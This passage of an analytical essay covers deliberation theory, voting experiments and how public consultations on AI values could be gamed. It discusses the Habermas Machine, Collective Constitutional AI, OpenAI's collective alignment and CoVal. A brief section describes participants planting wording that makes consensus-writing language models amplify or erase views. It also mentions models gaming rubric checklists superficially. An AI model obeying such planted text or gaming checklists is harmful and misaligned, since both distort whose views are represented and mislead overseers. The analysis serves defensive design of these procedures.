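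- Both of the others are cautious and have good results. She gains by lying, as before.
- Both of the others are relaxed and have bad results. If she lies, they will let the model answer although all three tests went badly, which even she opposes.

If both situations matter equally to her, honesty is her best choice when

((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p)/(p³ + (1 − p)³),

where p is the accuracy of each test. When p is 70%, she is honest as long as q is no more than 57%. A cautious panelist with a good result faces the mirror image of this choice and is honest as long as q is at least 43%. Everyone is therefore honest if q is between 43% and 57%. Tests that are right 90% of the time widen the range to between 26% and 74%, because a panelist with a bad result then has more reason to expect that the others have bad results too.

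*In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) gives a similar condition. Honest equilibria exist if and only if people of every preference type expect most of the group to share their type. These expectations can't all be correct, but people can still hold them because of the same tendency that the Bayesian truth serum relies on. A reliable poll would undermine honesty here too.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that asking people to declare their biases before they speak discourages them from sharing what they know, even though many organisers of public consultations would consider such declarations good practice.

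A unanimity rule makes honesty harder to sustain. If the model may answer only when all three panelists agree, a relaxed panelist can exaggerate without risk, because she can still veto the answer if the other reports convince her that the model is unreliable. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, under unanimity, full honesty is an equilibrium only if the members could never disagree after sharing everything they know. They assume that everyone agrees on what each piece of evidence supports, which ought to make honesty easier. The result counts against the rule from the first section that gives every participant a veto.

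### Changing the voting rule doesn't fix the discussion

If people can talk before they vote, the choice between voting rules other than unanimity may matter little. Gerardi and Yariv (2006) prove in *Deliberative Voting* that if a jury can communicate freely, every rule short of unanimity has the same set of equilibrium outcomes. If a group can reach an outcome under one of these rules, it can reach it under another by settling on that outcome during the discussion and then voting for it unanimously. No single vote can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently, and the incentives to be honest in the discussion don't depend on how the organiser counts the votes. The result extends to more than two options and to rules such as plurality and Borda count.

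The theorem concerns what can happen, so groups may still behave differently under different rules. But it shows why a strategyproof voting rule is not enough. Such a rule removes the incentive to vote dishonestly, but people may still gain by hiding or misstating what they know during the discussion.

The theorem doesn't cover random dictatorship, because any ballot might decide the result. Under this rule Dana would vote honestly, but she would still lie about her test. If the draw picks her, her announcement doesn't matter. If it picks a cautious panelist, her announcement matters only when both of the others have good results, as before.

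Public consultations are much larger than juries. *Deliberation and Voting* (Odora 2025) considers voters who agree on the right choice in some circumstances and divide along ideological lines in others. If such an electorate is large enough, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule. Many questions about AI involve this mix of agreement and disagreement. Nearly everyone wants a model to refuse if its medical answers are dangerously wrong, but people disagree about what it should do if the answers are correct.

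The result doesn't show how much people would lie, though. One message among thousands, like one vote, hardly ever changes the decision, so even a slight dislike of lying could outweigh the expected gain. Organised groups and people with large audiences are a bigger worry, because their messages can change many votes.

### Evidence that others can check

So far, nobody could check Dana's claim about her test. In practice, she could save the conversation and let the others ask the model the same question.

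*Deliberation with Evidence* (Mathis, 2011) shows that verifiable evidence reverses both of Austen-Smith and Feddersen's conclusions. Unanimity becomes the only voting rule that always leads people to share everything they know, and uncertainty about preferences generally prevents full sharing.

Suppose each of the three panelists can hide a test result but can't fake one. If the others know that Dana wants the model to answer, they will take her silence to mean that her test went badly, so hiding the result doesn't help her. If they don't know her preferences, they can't interpret her silence, because a relaxed panelist would want to hide a bad result and a cautious one might want to hide a good one. Unanimity solves this problem because a cautious panelist with a veto has no need to hide good results, so silence can only mean a bad one.

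This reasoning holds only if everyone knows that Dana has a result to show. In an open consultation, someone who stays silent may never have tested the model. Someone else may have run fifty tests and shown only the three that suit her. An organiser could prevent both problems by giving each participant a fixed set of questions to ask the model and recording all the answers.

Recording works for factual claims about what a model will do. If a panelist says the model gets drug doses wrong, the others can read the transcript and ask a pharmacist. It doesn't work for claims about values, because no transcript can show whether a panelist really believes that adults may decide for themselves about legal risks, or whether she would feel patronised by a refusal. In the models above, values are fixed thresholds, such as Dana's 1/6, and people exchange only facts.

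Moral arguments are a partial exception, since listeners can judge for themselves whether an argument persuades them. In *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, Hafer and Landa (2015) model debates among people who find different arguments convincing, and show that some debate rules always give speakers an incentive to reveal everything before a majority vote. The key condition is that speakers can restart the debate before every vote on the agenda. A panel deciding on twenty principles should therefore let speakers reopen the debate before each vote, rather than hold a single debate at the start.

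### How honest people are in experiments

People lie much less in the laboratory than these models predict. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested groups of three or six, some of which held a straw poll before voting. Everyone in a group wanted the same result, so nobody had a reason to lie, yet about 5% of the reports were false, according to Le Quement and Marcin. Some false reports are therefore probably mistakes.

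In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) gave some groups common interests and others conflicting ones. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, with or without a free discussion first. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different results, much as theory predicts. Discussion narrowed the differences and improved decisions under every rule. People generally revealed what they knew, and their messages were good predictors of the group's choice.

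But participants in that experiment didn't know each other's preferences, which can encourage honesty, and they could write whatever they liked. Le Quement and Marcin removed both conditions. They put 384 students in Bonn into groups of three, and each group guessed by majority vote whether a jar contained mostly red or mostly blue balls. Each student had a favoured colour and earned four times as much when the group correctly guessed that colour as when it correctly guessed the other. In half the sessions, each student privately saw one ball from the jar and then sent a one-word message, "red" or "blue". Everyone knew which colour each member favoured.

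| Student's position | Lied when the ball was the other colour | Lied when the ball was her favoured colour |
|---|---|---|
| All three favour the same colour | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Mixed group, in the majority | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| Mixed group, in the minority | 21.9% | 1.0% |

The minority student is in Dana's position. If the others believe her and vote in their own interest, she should lie every time she sees a ball of the other colour, but minority students who saw one lied only 22% of the time. The majority students also trusted the minority's messages about as much as each other's, although in theory they should have ignored the minority's.

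The averages combine two groups of students: about 82% consistently told the truth, and 18% consistently lied when the ball was the other colour. The liars used the best-paying voting strategy 60% of the time, compared with 24% for the truth-tellers. Le Quement and Marcin conclude that most students were honest because they hadn't worked out how to gain by lying. Students' aversion to lying, measured in a separate test, explained little of the difference overall, but among those who lied at least once, it was strongly related to how often they lied.

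The stakes were also very low. A student in Dana's position would have gained about 13 euro cents per round by lying, if the others had believed her and voted in their own interest. The experiment therefore can't show how honestly people would act if they had more to gain.

Another experiment suggests that lying aversion is only part of the explanation. Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, paid every member of a group of three if the group guessed the right colour, and paid a smaller bonus to anyone who personally voted red. This gave people a reason to talk the others into voting blue while voting red themselves. Yet people who had seen a red signal reported it honestly 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the voting rule and the size of the bonus, and people who had seen a blue signal did so about 85% of the time. The groups chose the colour that most of their signals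 favoured 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 64% in the best equilibrium.

If participants had only disliked lying, they would more often have reported honestly and then voted for the bonus. Breitmoser and Valasek think participants overestimated the accuracy of the signals, which were right only 60% of the time, and so overestimated the importance of honesty. When they allowed for this error, their model could explain 87% of the behaviour, up from about 40%.

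*The Value of Consensus* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017), an earlier paper on the same kind of game, estimates that 20% to 26% of people did try to exploit the others under majority rule, but practically nobody did when the group had to reach a consensus. This doesn't contradict the theorem about unanimity, because everyone in the game wanted the group to guess correctly and differed from the group only in how they wanted to vote themselves. A consensus rule may therefore suit panelists who worry about how their own votes will look, but it is a poor choice for panelists who want different policies.

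These experiments let people communicate for free. When another experiment made communication costly, the differences between voting rules returned, because people kept communicating at a high rate only when the group needed a consensus. Adding an expert increased communication but did not necessarily improve decisions.

Even honest discussion can make a group's judgments less accurate. In *Getting it right*, Woon (2025) asked small groups to judge whether politically relevant statements were true. Discussion made the groups more accurate when individuals were likely to be wrong, but less accurate when individuals were likely to be right.

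### How honesty wears off

People become less honest when their interests clash and they have time to learn that lying works. In an experiment at Hamburg University, 468 people voted in groups of six on three policies. Three members of each group had some information about which of two situations they were in, and the other three had none. In one situation, policy A was best for everyone. In the other, interests conflicted:

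| Policy | Points for each informed member | Points for each uninformed member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 20 |

Informed members who learned that interests conflicted had a reason to deny it, so that the others would waste their votes on A. When all six could chat, the informed members told this lie as a group 22% of the time. They did so 11% of the time when only they could write messages, and 35% of the time when they could also confer in private first. The difference between 22% and 35% could be due to chance, but the difference between 11% and 35% is too large for that.

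Each person played 20 rounds with changing partners. The informed members lied more as the game went on, especially after a lie had worked or after all the uninformed members of their previous group had voted for C. The uninformed members also became less trusting. When the informed members reported no conflict, the share of uninformed members who voted for A dropped by about two percentage points per round. Rude messages from the informed members reduced cooperation further. People still voted for the efficient policies more often with discussion than without it, but the advantage shrank over time.

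If a developer's staff joined a public discussion about their own model, they would be like the experiment's informed members, because they would know better than anyone else whether a proposed rule served the public or only the company. The experiment suggests that they shouldn't confer in private first.

### Whether strangers online would be honest

Some of the reasons for honesty in these experiments would apply to strangers who discuss AI principles online. Aversion to lying is probably one of them, since the participants in Bonn and Hamburg were also anonymous to each other. But it may not keep people honest when the stakes are higher or when they are loyal to others, and it didn't stop the business owners in Amravati from favouring family and friends.

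Many people would also stay honest because they wouldn't see how a lie could help, especially if they take part only once and have no time to learn. This protection is weak against campaigns, because a group that works out a useful lie once can pass it on to all its members.

Most students in Bonn were honest even when they could send only one word, so free-form conversation matters less than one might expect. It also lets people be rude, and rudeness damaged cooperation in Hamburg and is common online.

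Repeated contact can't explain the honesty in Bonn or Hamburg, because partners changed every round. With repetition, people mostly learned how to lie. Members of a citizens' panel that meets over several weekends, however, can remember who misled them. Anonymous commenters on a website don't risk being remembered for misleading others, and they can come back under another name.

Strangers also don't know each other's preferences until they state their positions. An organiser could therefore ask everyone to report what they have seen the model do before anyone says what it should do. This order helps when nobody can check the reports. If people can prove what they saw but can also hide it, Mathis's result supports the opposite order, because listeners need to know what a speaker wants to interpret her silence. If the organiser records every test, the order matters much less.

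## Discussion that narrows the kind of disagreement

Discussion can help even when nobody has private information to share. People who still disagree afterward may at least agree on what the disagreement is about. If their views then fit along a single line, a majority vote on each proposition gives consistent results and offers no opportunity for manipulation.

### Five panelists in a line

Suppose five panelists vote on the three propositions from the first panel: (a) adults may decide for themselves about legal risks, (b) the model can inform them accurately, and (c) the model should answer. Proposition (c) is true if and only if (a) and (b) are both true.

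| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panelist 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panelist 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Panelist 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Panelist 5 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | No |

These panelists satisfy unidimensional alignment because, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. Panelists 1 and 2 support a and c, and Panelists 1 to 4 support b.

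The majority's answers match Panelist 3's because she stands in the middle of the line. The winning side of each vote starts at one end of the line and includes more than half the panel, so it always includes her. Her answers are consistent, so the group's are too. Dietrich and List showed that majority voting on each proposition is non-manipulable whether or not the panelists line up this way.

The original panel of three could not form a line. One panelist was alone in accepting c, another in rejecting b and the third in rejecting a, so all three would have had to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. If a discussion of the evidence had convinced Panelist 2 that the model is accurate, she would have accepted all three propositions. The panel would then have disagreed only about whether adults may decide for themselves, and therefore about whether the model should answer.

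One ballot can break the line and make the group contradict itself again. If Panelist 5 in the table above claims to accept a while still rejecting b and c, then a passes three to two, b passes four to one, and c fails. If the organiser accepts this result, it is worse for her, because the group now disagrees with her on a as well as b. But if the organiser discards contradictory results, the panel no longer endorses b, which may be all she wanted. The organiser could refuse ballots that don't fit the line, but that would exclude people who sincerely think that adults may decide and that the model is inaccurate.

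### The same idea for rankings

The corresponding condition for rankings is single-peakedness. It holds if the options can be put in a single order so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. For example, a model might refuse questions about drug doses, answer them but log them for review, or answer freely. If people see these options as steps towards more access to information, someone who most wants the model to refuse will prefer logging to answering freely.

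When everyone's ranking fits the line and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option, and nobody gains by lying. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) note in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that later research found opportunities for manipulation, but that these involve rankings that don't fit the line.

A line also limits the power of whoever sets the agenda. In the lottery example with nine panelists, majorities preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. An organiser who wanted X to win could start with a vote between Y and Z. Y would win that vote and then lose to X. If she wanted Z, she could start with X against Y. When there is a line, the median voter's favourite wins whatever the order of the votes.

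### What happened in deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and answer the same questions again at the end. List and colleagues used nine such polls, in which people had ranked between three and five options on 13 issues. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most people and calculated

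S = m/n,

where n is the number of participants and m is the number whose rankings fit the line. For the nine panelists above, S is 6/9, because any line leaves out three of them.

The last two columns compare participants who scored higher and lower on factual questions after the discussion, and cover ten of the 13 issues:

| Earlier public attention | Average S before | Average S after | Change, better informed | Change, less informed |
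|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (seven issues) | 49% | 63% | +21 points | +13 points |
| Moderate (three issues) | 31% | 42% | +13 points | +10 points |
| High (three issues) | 75% | 74% | +8 points | −11 points |

The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share tax revenue. Few people had thought about this before, and the options had a natural order, from no sharing to compulsory sharing. An experiment within that poll suggests that the discussion itself caused the rise. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half discussed the local airport first. In each half, most or all of the rise on revenue sharing came while they were discussing it.

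People didn't simply converge on the same answer. Agreement about the best option fell on nine of the 13 issues.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that discussion makes majority voting safe. Even on the issues with the largest gains, 37% of participants still didn't fit the line afterwards. Nine of the 13 issues concerned electricity in Texas. The 75% for well-known issues is less impressive than it looks, because S can't fall below about 67% when people rank three options without ties. Even before the discussion, every issue had an option that no other option could beat in a majority vote. The discussion changed which option that was on eight issues, so it affected which option won more than whether any option could win.

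The polls also measured rankings, not yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions. If the pattern carries over, discussion should help most with questions few people have considered, such as whether a chatbot should log questions about drug doses, and least with familiar controversies.

### How a group might fall into line

List and colleagues describe three steps. People first settle on what the choice is about, then agree where each option stands, and finally rank the options by how close they are to their own favourite. In a discussion about energy, for example, they might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. The larger gains among better-informed participants suggest that people did more than copy the rankings of politicians they like.

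Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, reports the criticism that the three steps require everyone to understand the line in the same way and place every option at the same point on it. Someone who thinks both sides have a point may also start to value balance for its own sake, which adds a second dimension.

Simulations suggest that a group can fall into line without these steps, but also that discussion can backfire. In the model that Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, studied, participants take turns announcing their rankings, and each listener moves to a ranking between her own and the one she has just heard. If r is her current ranking and s is the announced one, she picks the ranking t that minimises

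√(b · d(r, t)² + (1 − b) · d(s, t)²),

where d is the distance between two rankings and b is the weight she gives her own view. Discussion usually brought the group closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows ties. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own views, it tended to create majority cycles instead of removing them.

Sahrani replicated this with 51 simulated voters and three options. No cycles remained when b was below 0.73. When b was between 0.73 and 0.85, even groups that started without a cycle could end up with one under one of the three measures of distance.

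Sahrani also shows how a participant could exploit such listeners. Suppose she ranks three drafts X, Y, Z, and everyone else ranks them Y, X, Z and gives her view as much weight as their own. If she announces X, Z, Y, the others move to the ranking halfway between, X, Y, Z, which is her true ranking. If she is honest, no strict ranking lies between hers and theirs, so they may not move. No fixed discussion procedure can rule out such lies in general, because the discussion and the vote together amount to one voting rule, to which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

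The order of speaking also affects the outcome. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, found that speaking first brought the group's final ranking closer to the speaker's original one by about 22% of the maximum distance. In groups of 51, the second speaker gained about half as much, and the fifth gained nothing. Only the first speaker announces an original opinion, because everyone else has already moved towards what they heard. The first speaker's advantage fell to about 5% when participants gave their own views at least as much weight as anyone else's.

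Groups in which the first speaker had more influence also tended to move further towards opinions that fit a single line. Some of this effect may therefore come from participants following whoever spoke first. They could avoid this by considering everyone's original opinion at once. Rafiee Rad and colleagues think this is unrealistic for people with limited memory, especially in large groups, but a language model can do it easily.

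### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the first large test of a language model as a mediator. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Up to five participants each write a short opinion, without talking to each other.
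2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model uses each participant's opinion to predict how she would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that elects a Condorcet winner if there is one.
4. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
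5. Participants write critiques of this statement. The system uses them to produce revised statements, and participants rank those.
6. Participants choose between the first statement and the winning revision.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were also less divided afterwards.

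The machine looks for a statement that people will endorse, which is different from getting them to disagree along one line. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine also doesn't inform participants. Being informed seemed to matter in the deliberative polls, where the participants who ended up knowing the most moved furthest towards a shared line.

### Which steps a participant could game

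A participant's opinion affects both the drafts and the predicted votes, so exaggerating it might move the statement closer to her view. Whether this works depends largely on how the system combines the predictions. An earlier version, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), could choose the statement with the highest total predicted agreement. Tessler and colleagues warn that this kind of method may reward people who exaggerate their likes or dislikes. Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, but people may still have other reasons to lie.

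The participants' own rankings are open to tactical voting. Suppose two people rank three statements X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, X, Z and one ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority prefers X to each of the others, so X wins. If the two who like Y best move X to the bottom of their rankings, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and the Schulze method gives a tie between X and Y. They would find this hard to plan, though, because participants don't talk to each other.

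People could also misrepresent their views in their critiques. The machine weighted majority and minority opinions fairly in its first statements but gave minorities extra weight after the critiques, so someone who knew this might write as though she belonged to a minority. The final choice is the safest step, since a majority vote between two statements gives nobody a reason to lie.

The machine avoided exact duplicates among the drafts, but it also had no other method for making them represent the whole group. If no draft expresses a participant's view, an honest ranking can't help her, so she has more reason to try to influence the drafting.

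*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested a cruder attack, in which a participant's text contains wording designed to make a model amplify one view, erase another or change the subject. The paper tested ordinary models asked to write consensus statements, not the Habermas Machine, and found serious weaknesses. Screening the texts, converting opinions into a structured form and further training the model substantially reduced the problem, although better screening may also encourage subtler attacks.

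### Letting AI representatives do the talking

The Habermas Machine still requires people to read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes a successor in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. People would have less to do, but the group's conclusions would depend on how closely changes in the representatives' positions match the changes people would have made themselves.

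A developer who relied on simulated debates between AI agents might mistake the model's habits for the public's considered view. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the initial answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In the two comparisons designed to be fairest, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their consensus was not a sign of accuracy. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents debated policy questions politely, and 35% to 50% of them changed position. But a group's final position depended little on its starting position, and the result was nearly the same when the agents produced monologues without hearing each other.

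AI agents can also join human discussions. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) suggests that a small share of agents can help a group agree faster without changing what it agrees on. With more agents, the group may converge on something its human members would not have chosen, and the result can look like ordinary consensus.

### Conformity and the secret ballot

Discussion could make a group look orderly by discouraging people from admitting that they disagree. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) proves that if social pressure has distorted what people report, no rule for combining those reports recovers the true consensus under every pattern of influence, unless everyone had the same favourite to begin with.

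The organiser can instead let people discuss in public and vote in secret. The deliberative polls similarly collected final opinions in individual questionnaires. Agreement usually fell, whereas it should have risen if participants had mainly been conforming. This is good evidence that discussion need not produce conformity, though the polls didn't compare secret votes with open ones. The Habermas Machine goes further by keeping participants apart throughout. Tessler and colleagues think this makes people more willing to say what they believe, but loses the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet.

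A secret ballot protects people who still hold their own opinion, but it doesn't restore an opinion that group loyalty has changed. Ferreira et al., in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, found that ten minutes of written discussion made people's choices about dividing money more equal, and that a sense of shared identity helped explain the change. Whether that is a distortion or a benefit depends on what one thinks discussion is for. In the experiment in *Deliberation in group decisions*, discussion made people more moderate even in like-minded groups, so it doesn't necessarily push people towards extremes.

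### Who chooses the line

Someone who can't gain by lying in the vote may still gain by influencing what people think the vote is about. In the earlier example of three policies for questions about drug doses, suppose four people most want the model to refuse, one wants it to log the questions, and four want it to answer freely.

If the discussion is about access to information, logging stands between refusing and answering freely. It is then the second choice of everyone at either end, and it beats each of the other policies by five votes to four. If the moderator instead presents the issue as how far a company should intrude on its users, logging looks the most intrusive and answering freely the least, so refusing stands in the middle. The four people who want free answers now prefer refusing to logging. Refusing therefore beats logging by eight votes to one and answering freely by five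 to four, so the winner changes even though nobody has lied or changed her favourite.

A language model that summarises the discussion could also narrow the kind of disagreement without anyone intending it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the argument that a system's training data, its goal and its way of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation should achieve.

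Organizers of large consultations must also decide how to group people. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 participants into 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters' statements. If each stage followed a simple majority, 216 people could control the result by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Assigning seats at random makes this very unlikely.

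Small groups can help people bargain honestly if they already see the positions on an issue as points along a single spectrum. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (2016) shows that when strategic participants bargain in groups of three, bargaining truthfully is an equilibrium that leads each group to its median position. But the model takes the structure of the disagreement as given, so it doesn't protect against a moderator who chooses that structure.

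Deliberative polls try to limit moderators' power by using balanced briefing materials and training moderators to intervene as little as possible. An organiser could also test for framing by randomly assigning participants to groups that discuss the same options under different descriptions, then comparing their secret votes. If logging wins in the groups that discussed access and refusing wins in the groups that discussed intrusion, the framing decided the result.

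## How exposed the existing public procedures for AI values are

Several companies have asked the public which values their AI systems should follow but kept the final decision for themselves. Participants therefore had less reason to misreport their views than in a binding vote. But the methods used to combine their answers sometimes gave a few people, or even one, a surprisingly large say.

### Collective Constitutional AI

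In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to let members of the public write a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" A survey company recruited the sample to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers left out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

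Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the votes became a model:

1. The organisers wrote 21 sample statements. Participants could add others after voting on at least 30. In total, 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
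2. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, and reworded some of the rest. This left 275.
3. The software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted.
4. Each statement got a score, the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained.
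5. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".
6. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and one on its own, keeping everything else the same.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists agree it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so a participant who lied to get a principle included could not have known how it would affect the model.

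### How a few votes can remove a principle

The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 139. Suppose a statement gets 70 votes from each group, and 63 people in the first group and 60 in the second agree with it. Its score is 0.90 × 0.857 = 0.77, so it is included. If four people in the second group switch to "disagree", the score falls to 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and it is excluded. Under simple majority rule, more than 50 people would have to switch to exclude it.

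Multiplying the shares is meant to stop a large group from overruling a small one by making each vote in the small group count for more. If the first group casts 112 of the 140 votes and the second casts 28, one vote in the second group moves the score about four times as much as one in the first.

That gives people a reason to join the smaller group, which they can do by voting as its members do on statements they don't care about. The rule isn't independent in Dietrich and List's sense, because a person's votes on one statement can affect the outcome for another. The cut-off also breaks independence, because statements compete for a limited number of places. A participant can help her favourite by voting against others she agrees with.

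A coordinated bloc could do more damage. If 50 people voted alike on everything and differently from everyone else, the software might treat them as a separate group. Any statement they all rejected would then score close to zero, however popular it was with the other 950 participants.

Participants could also propose loaded statements. Someone might write, "The AI should be polite and should never discuss religion", hoping that people would agree with the whole statement because of the first half. The organisers' screening removed statements that were unclear or off topic, but a clear statement that combined two ideas could still get both into the constitution.

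None of these attacks seems to have happened. Huang and colleagues report only duplicate, nonsensical and irrelevant proposals, and confused answers in early trials. The best evidence that such attacks could work comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds users' corrections to misleading posts. A correction appears only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, a rule that resembles the Polis score. In simulations that Truong and colleagues published in 2025, 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful corrections of their choice. When a rule requires support from different camps, a small group can easily block a proposal but would find it fairly hard to push one through.

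The organisers' choices probably mattered more than any dishonest vote could have. The median statement scored 0.70, so a slightly lower cut-off would have let in half of the statements. The organisers also rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI publishes its rules for how models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked people about specific answers instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking.

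Participants didn't see the Model Spec. OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, a language model read the rankings and explanations, proposed changes, and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed the changes and a language model judged whether the participants' explanations supported them. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

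Under this procedure, people who agree with the Spec change nothing, so someone who wants a new rule has a reason to exaggerate her disagreement. She could also add wording to her explanation meant to make the language model that reads it overstate how many people share her view. The earlier tests of models that write consensus statements found them seriously vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, but OpenAI doesn't report that anyone tried it.

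The company also chose the prompts and produced the answers. If the rankings are later used to train a reward model, the number of near-identical answers in a comparison set can change the rewards the model learns, as Halpern and colleagues explain. An organiser who includes three versions of the same cautious answer can therefore change the result even if all participants are honest.

### One person's criterion

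The same participants also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). OpenAI published these ratings in January 2026 as a dataset called CoVal. For each prompt, people rated six criteria and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, explain how they turned the ratings into a score for a model's answer. Each criterion that the answer satisfies contributes

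(mean rating) × (number of raters)^(1/4),

and they divide the total by the highest score an answer could get.

Using the mean invites exaggeration. Suppose 12 people rate a criterion at +2 and four rate it at −2. The mean is +1, so a model should follow the criterion. If the four rate it at −10 instead, the mean falls to −1 and the model should avoid it. The median is +2 in both cases.

The criteria that participants wrote themselves are a bigger weakness. Nobody else saw them, so each has only one rating, from the person who wrote it:

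| Criterion | Raters | Mean rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to participants | 16 | +5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Written by one participant | 1 | +10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Three criteria written by one participant | 1 each | +10 | 3 × 10 = 30 |

One enthusiastic author therefore counts as much as 16 people with a fairly strong opinion, and she can write several criteria. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset, with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They chose these mainly for their high average ratings, and a criterion whose only rating is +10 has the highest possible average.

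Participants couldn't choose their prompts, which makes it hard for one person to target a topic but does little to stop a group. Fifty people who each review 20 prompts complete 1,000 reviews, and the published dataset has 986 prompts. If prompts are assigned at random, the group's members will see nearly two-thirds of them between them. All 50 could add the same criterion in every review, provided it was general enough that the organisers wouldn't remove it as irrelevant.

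Again, nobody has shown that participants did this. The removed entries included "+1" and "I like this", which look like carelessness. When the researchers tested the scores on new answers with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, so the ratings contained some information about their preferences. Hitzig and colleagues describe CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosing models. The gaming they warn about is by models that learn to satisfy a checklist superficially. But participants in a future round could read the formula before taking part.

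In this case, a simple remedy would be for the organiser to show each new criterion to other participants before it counts, and to use the median rating.

### Consultations without a vote

Anthropic's more recent consultations have been less like votes. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that sets out its own vision for Claude's values (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). People inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models, according to *Claude's Constitution*.

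Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. People in such meetings can't enter twice or send a bot, but they can present their own opinion as their tradition's. A company that hears from one or two people per tradition would find that hard to detect.

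In December 2025, Anthropic ran a much larger exercise, inviting Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports answers from 159 countries in 70 languages. Fifty false interviews would be only 0.06% of the total and would hardly affect the percentages. But the published results also quote individual stories, and an invented one could influence readers if Anthropic chose it. Any influence on Claude would be indirect. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that the team behind the study uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, evaluations and products, but it gives no formula that a participant could exploit.

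Other data may affect many developers' models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, the dataset of choices between model answers discussed in the earlier section on random dictatorship. A participant who wanted to influence models could always pick the answers closest to her cause, but she would have little reason to plan anything more elaborate because she wouldn't know which company would use the data or how.

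### Repeated and automated answers

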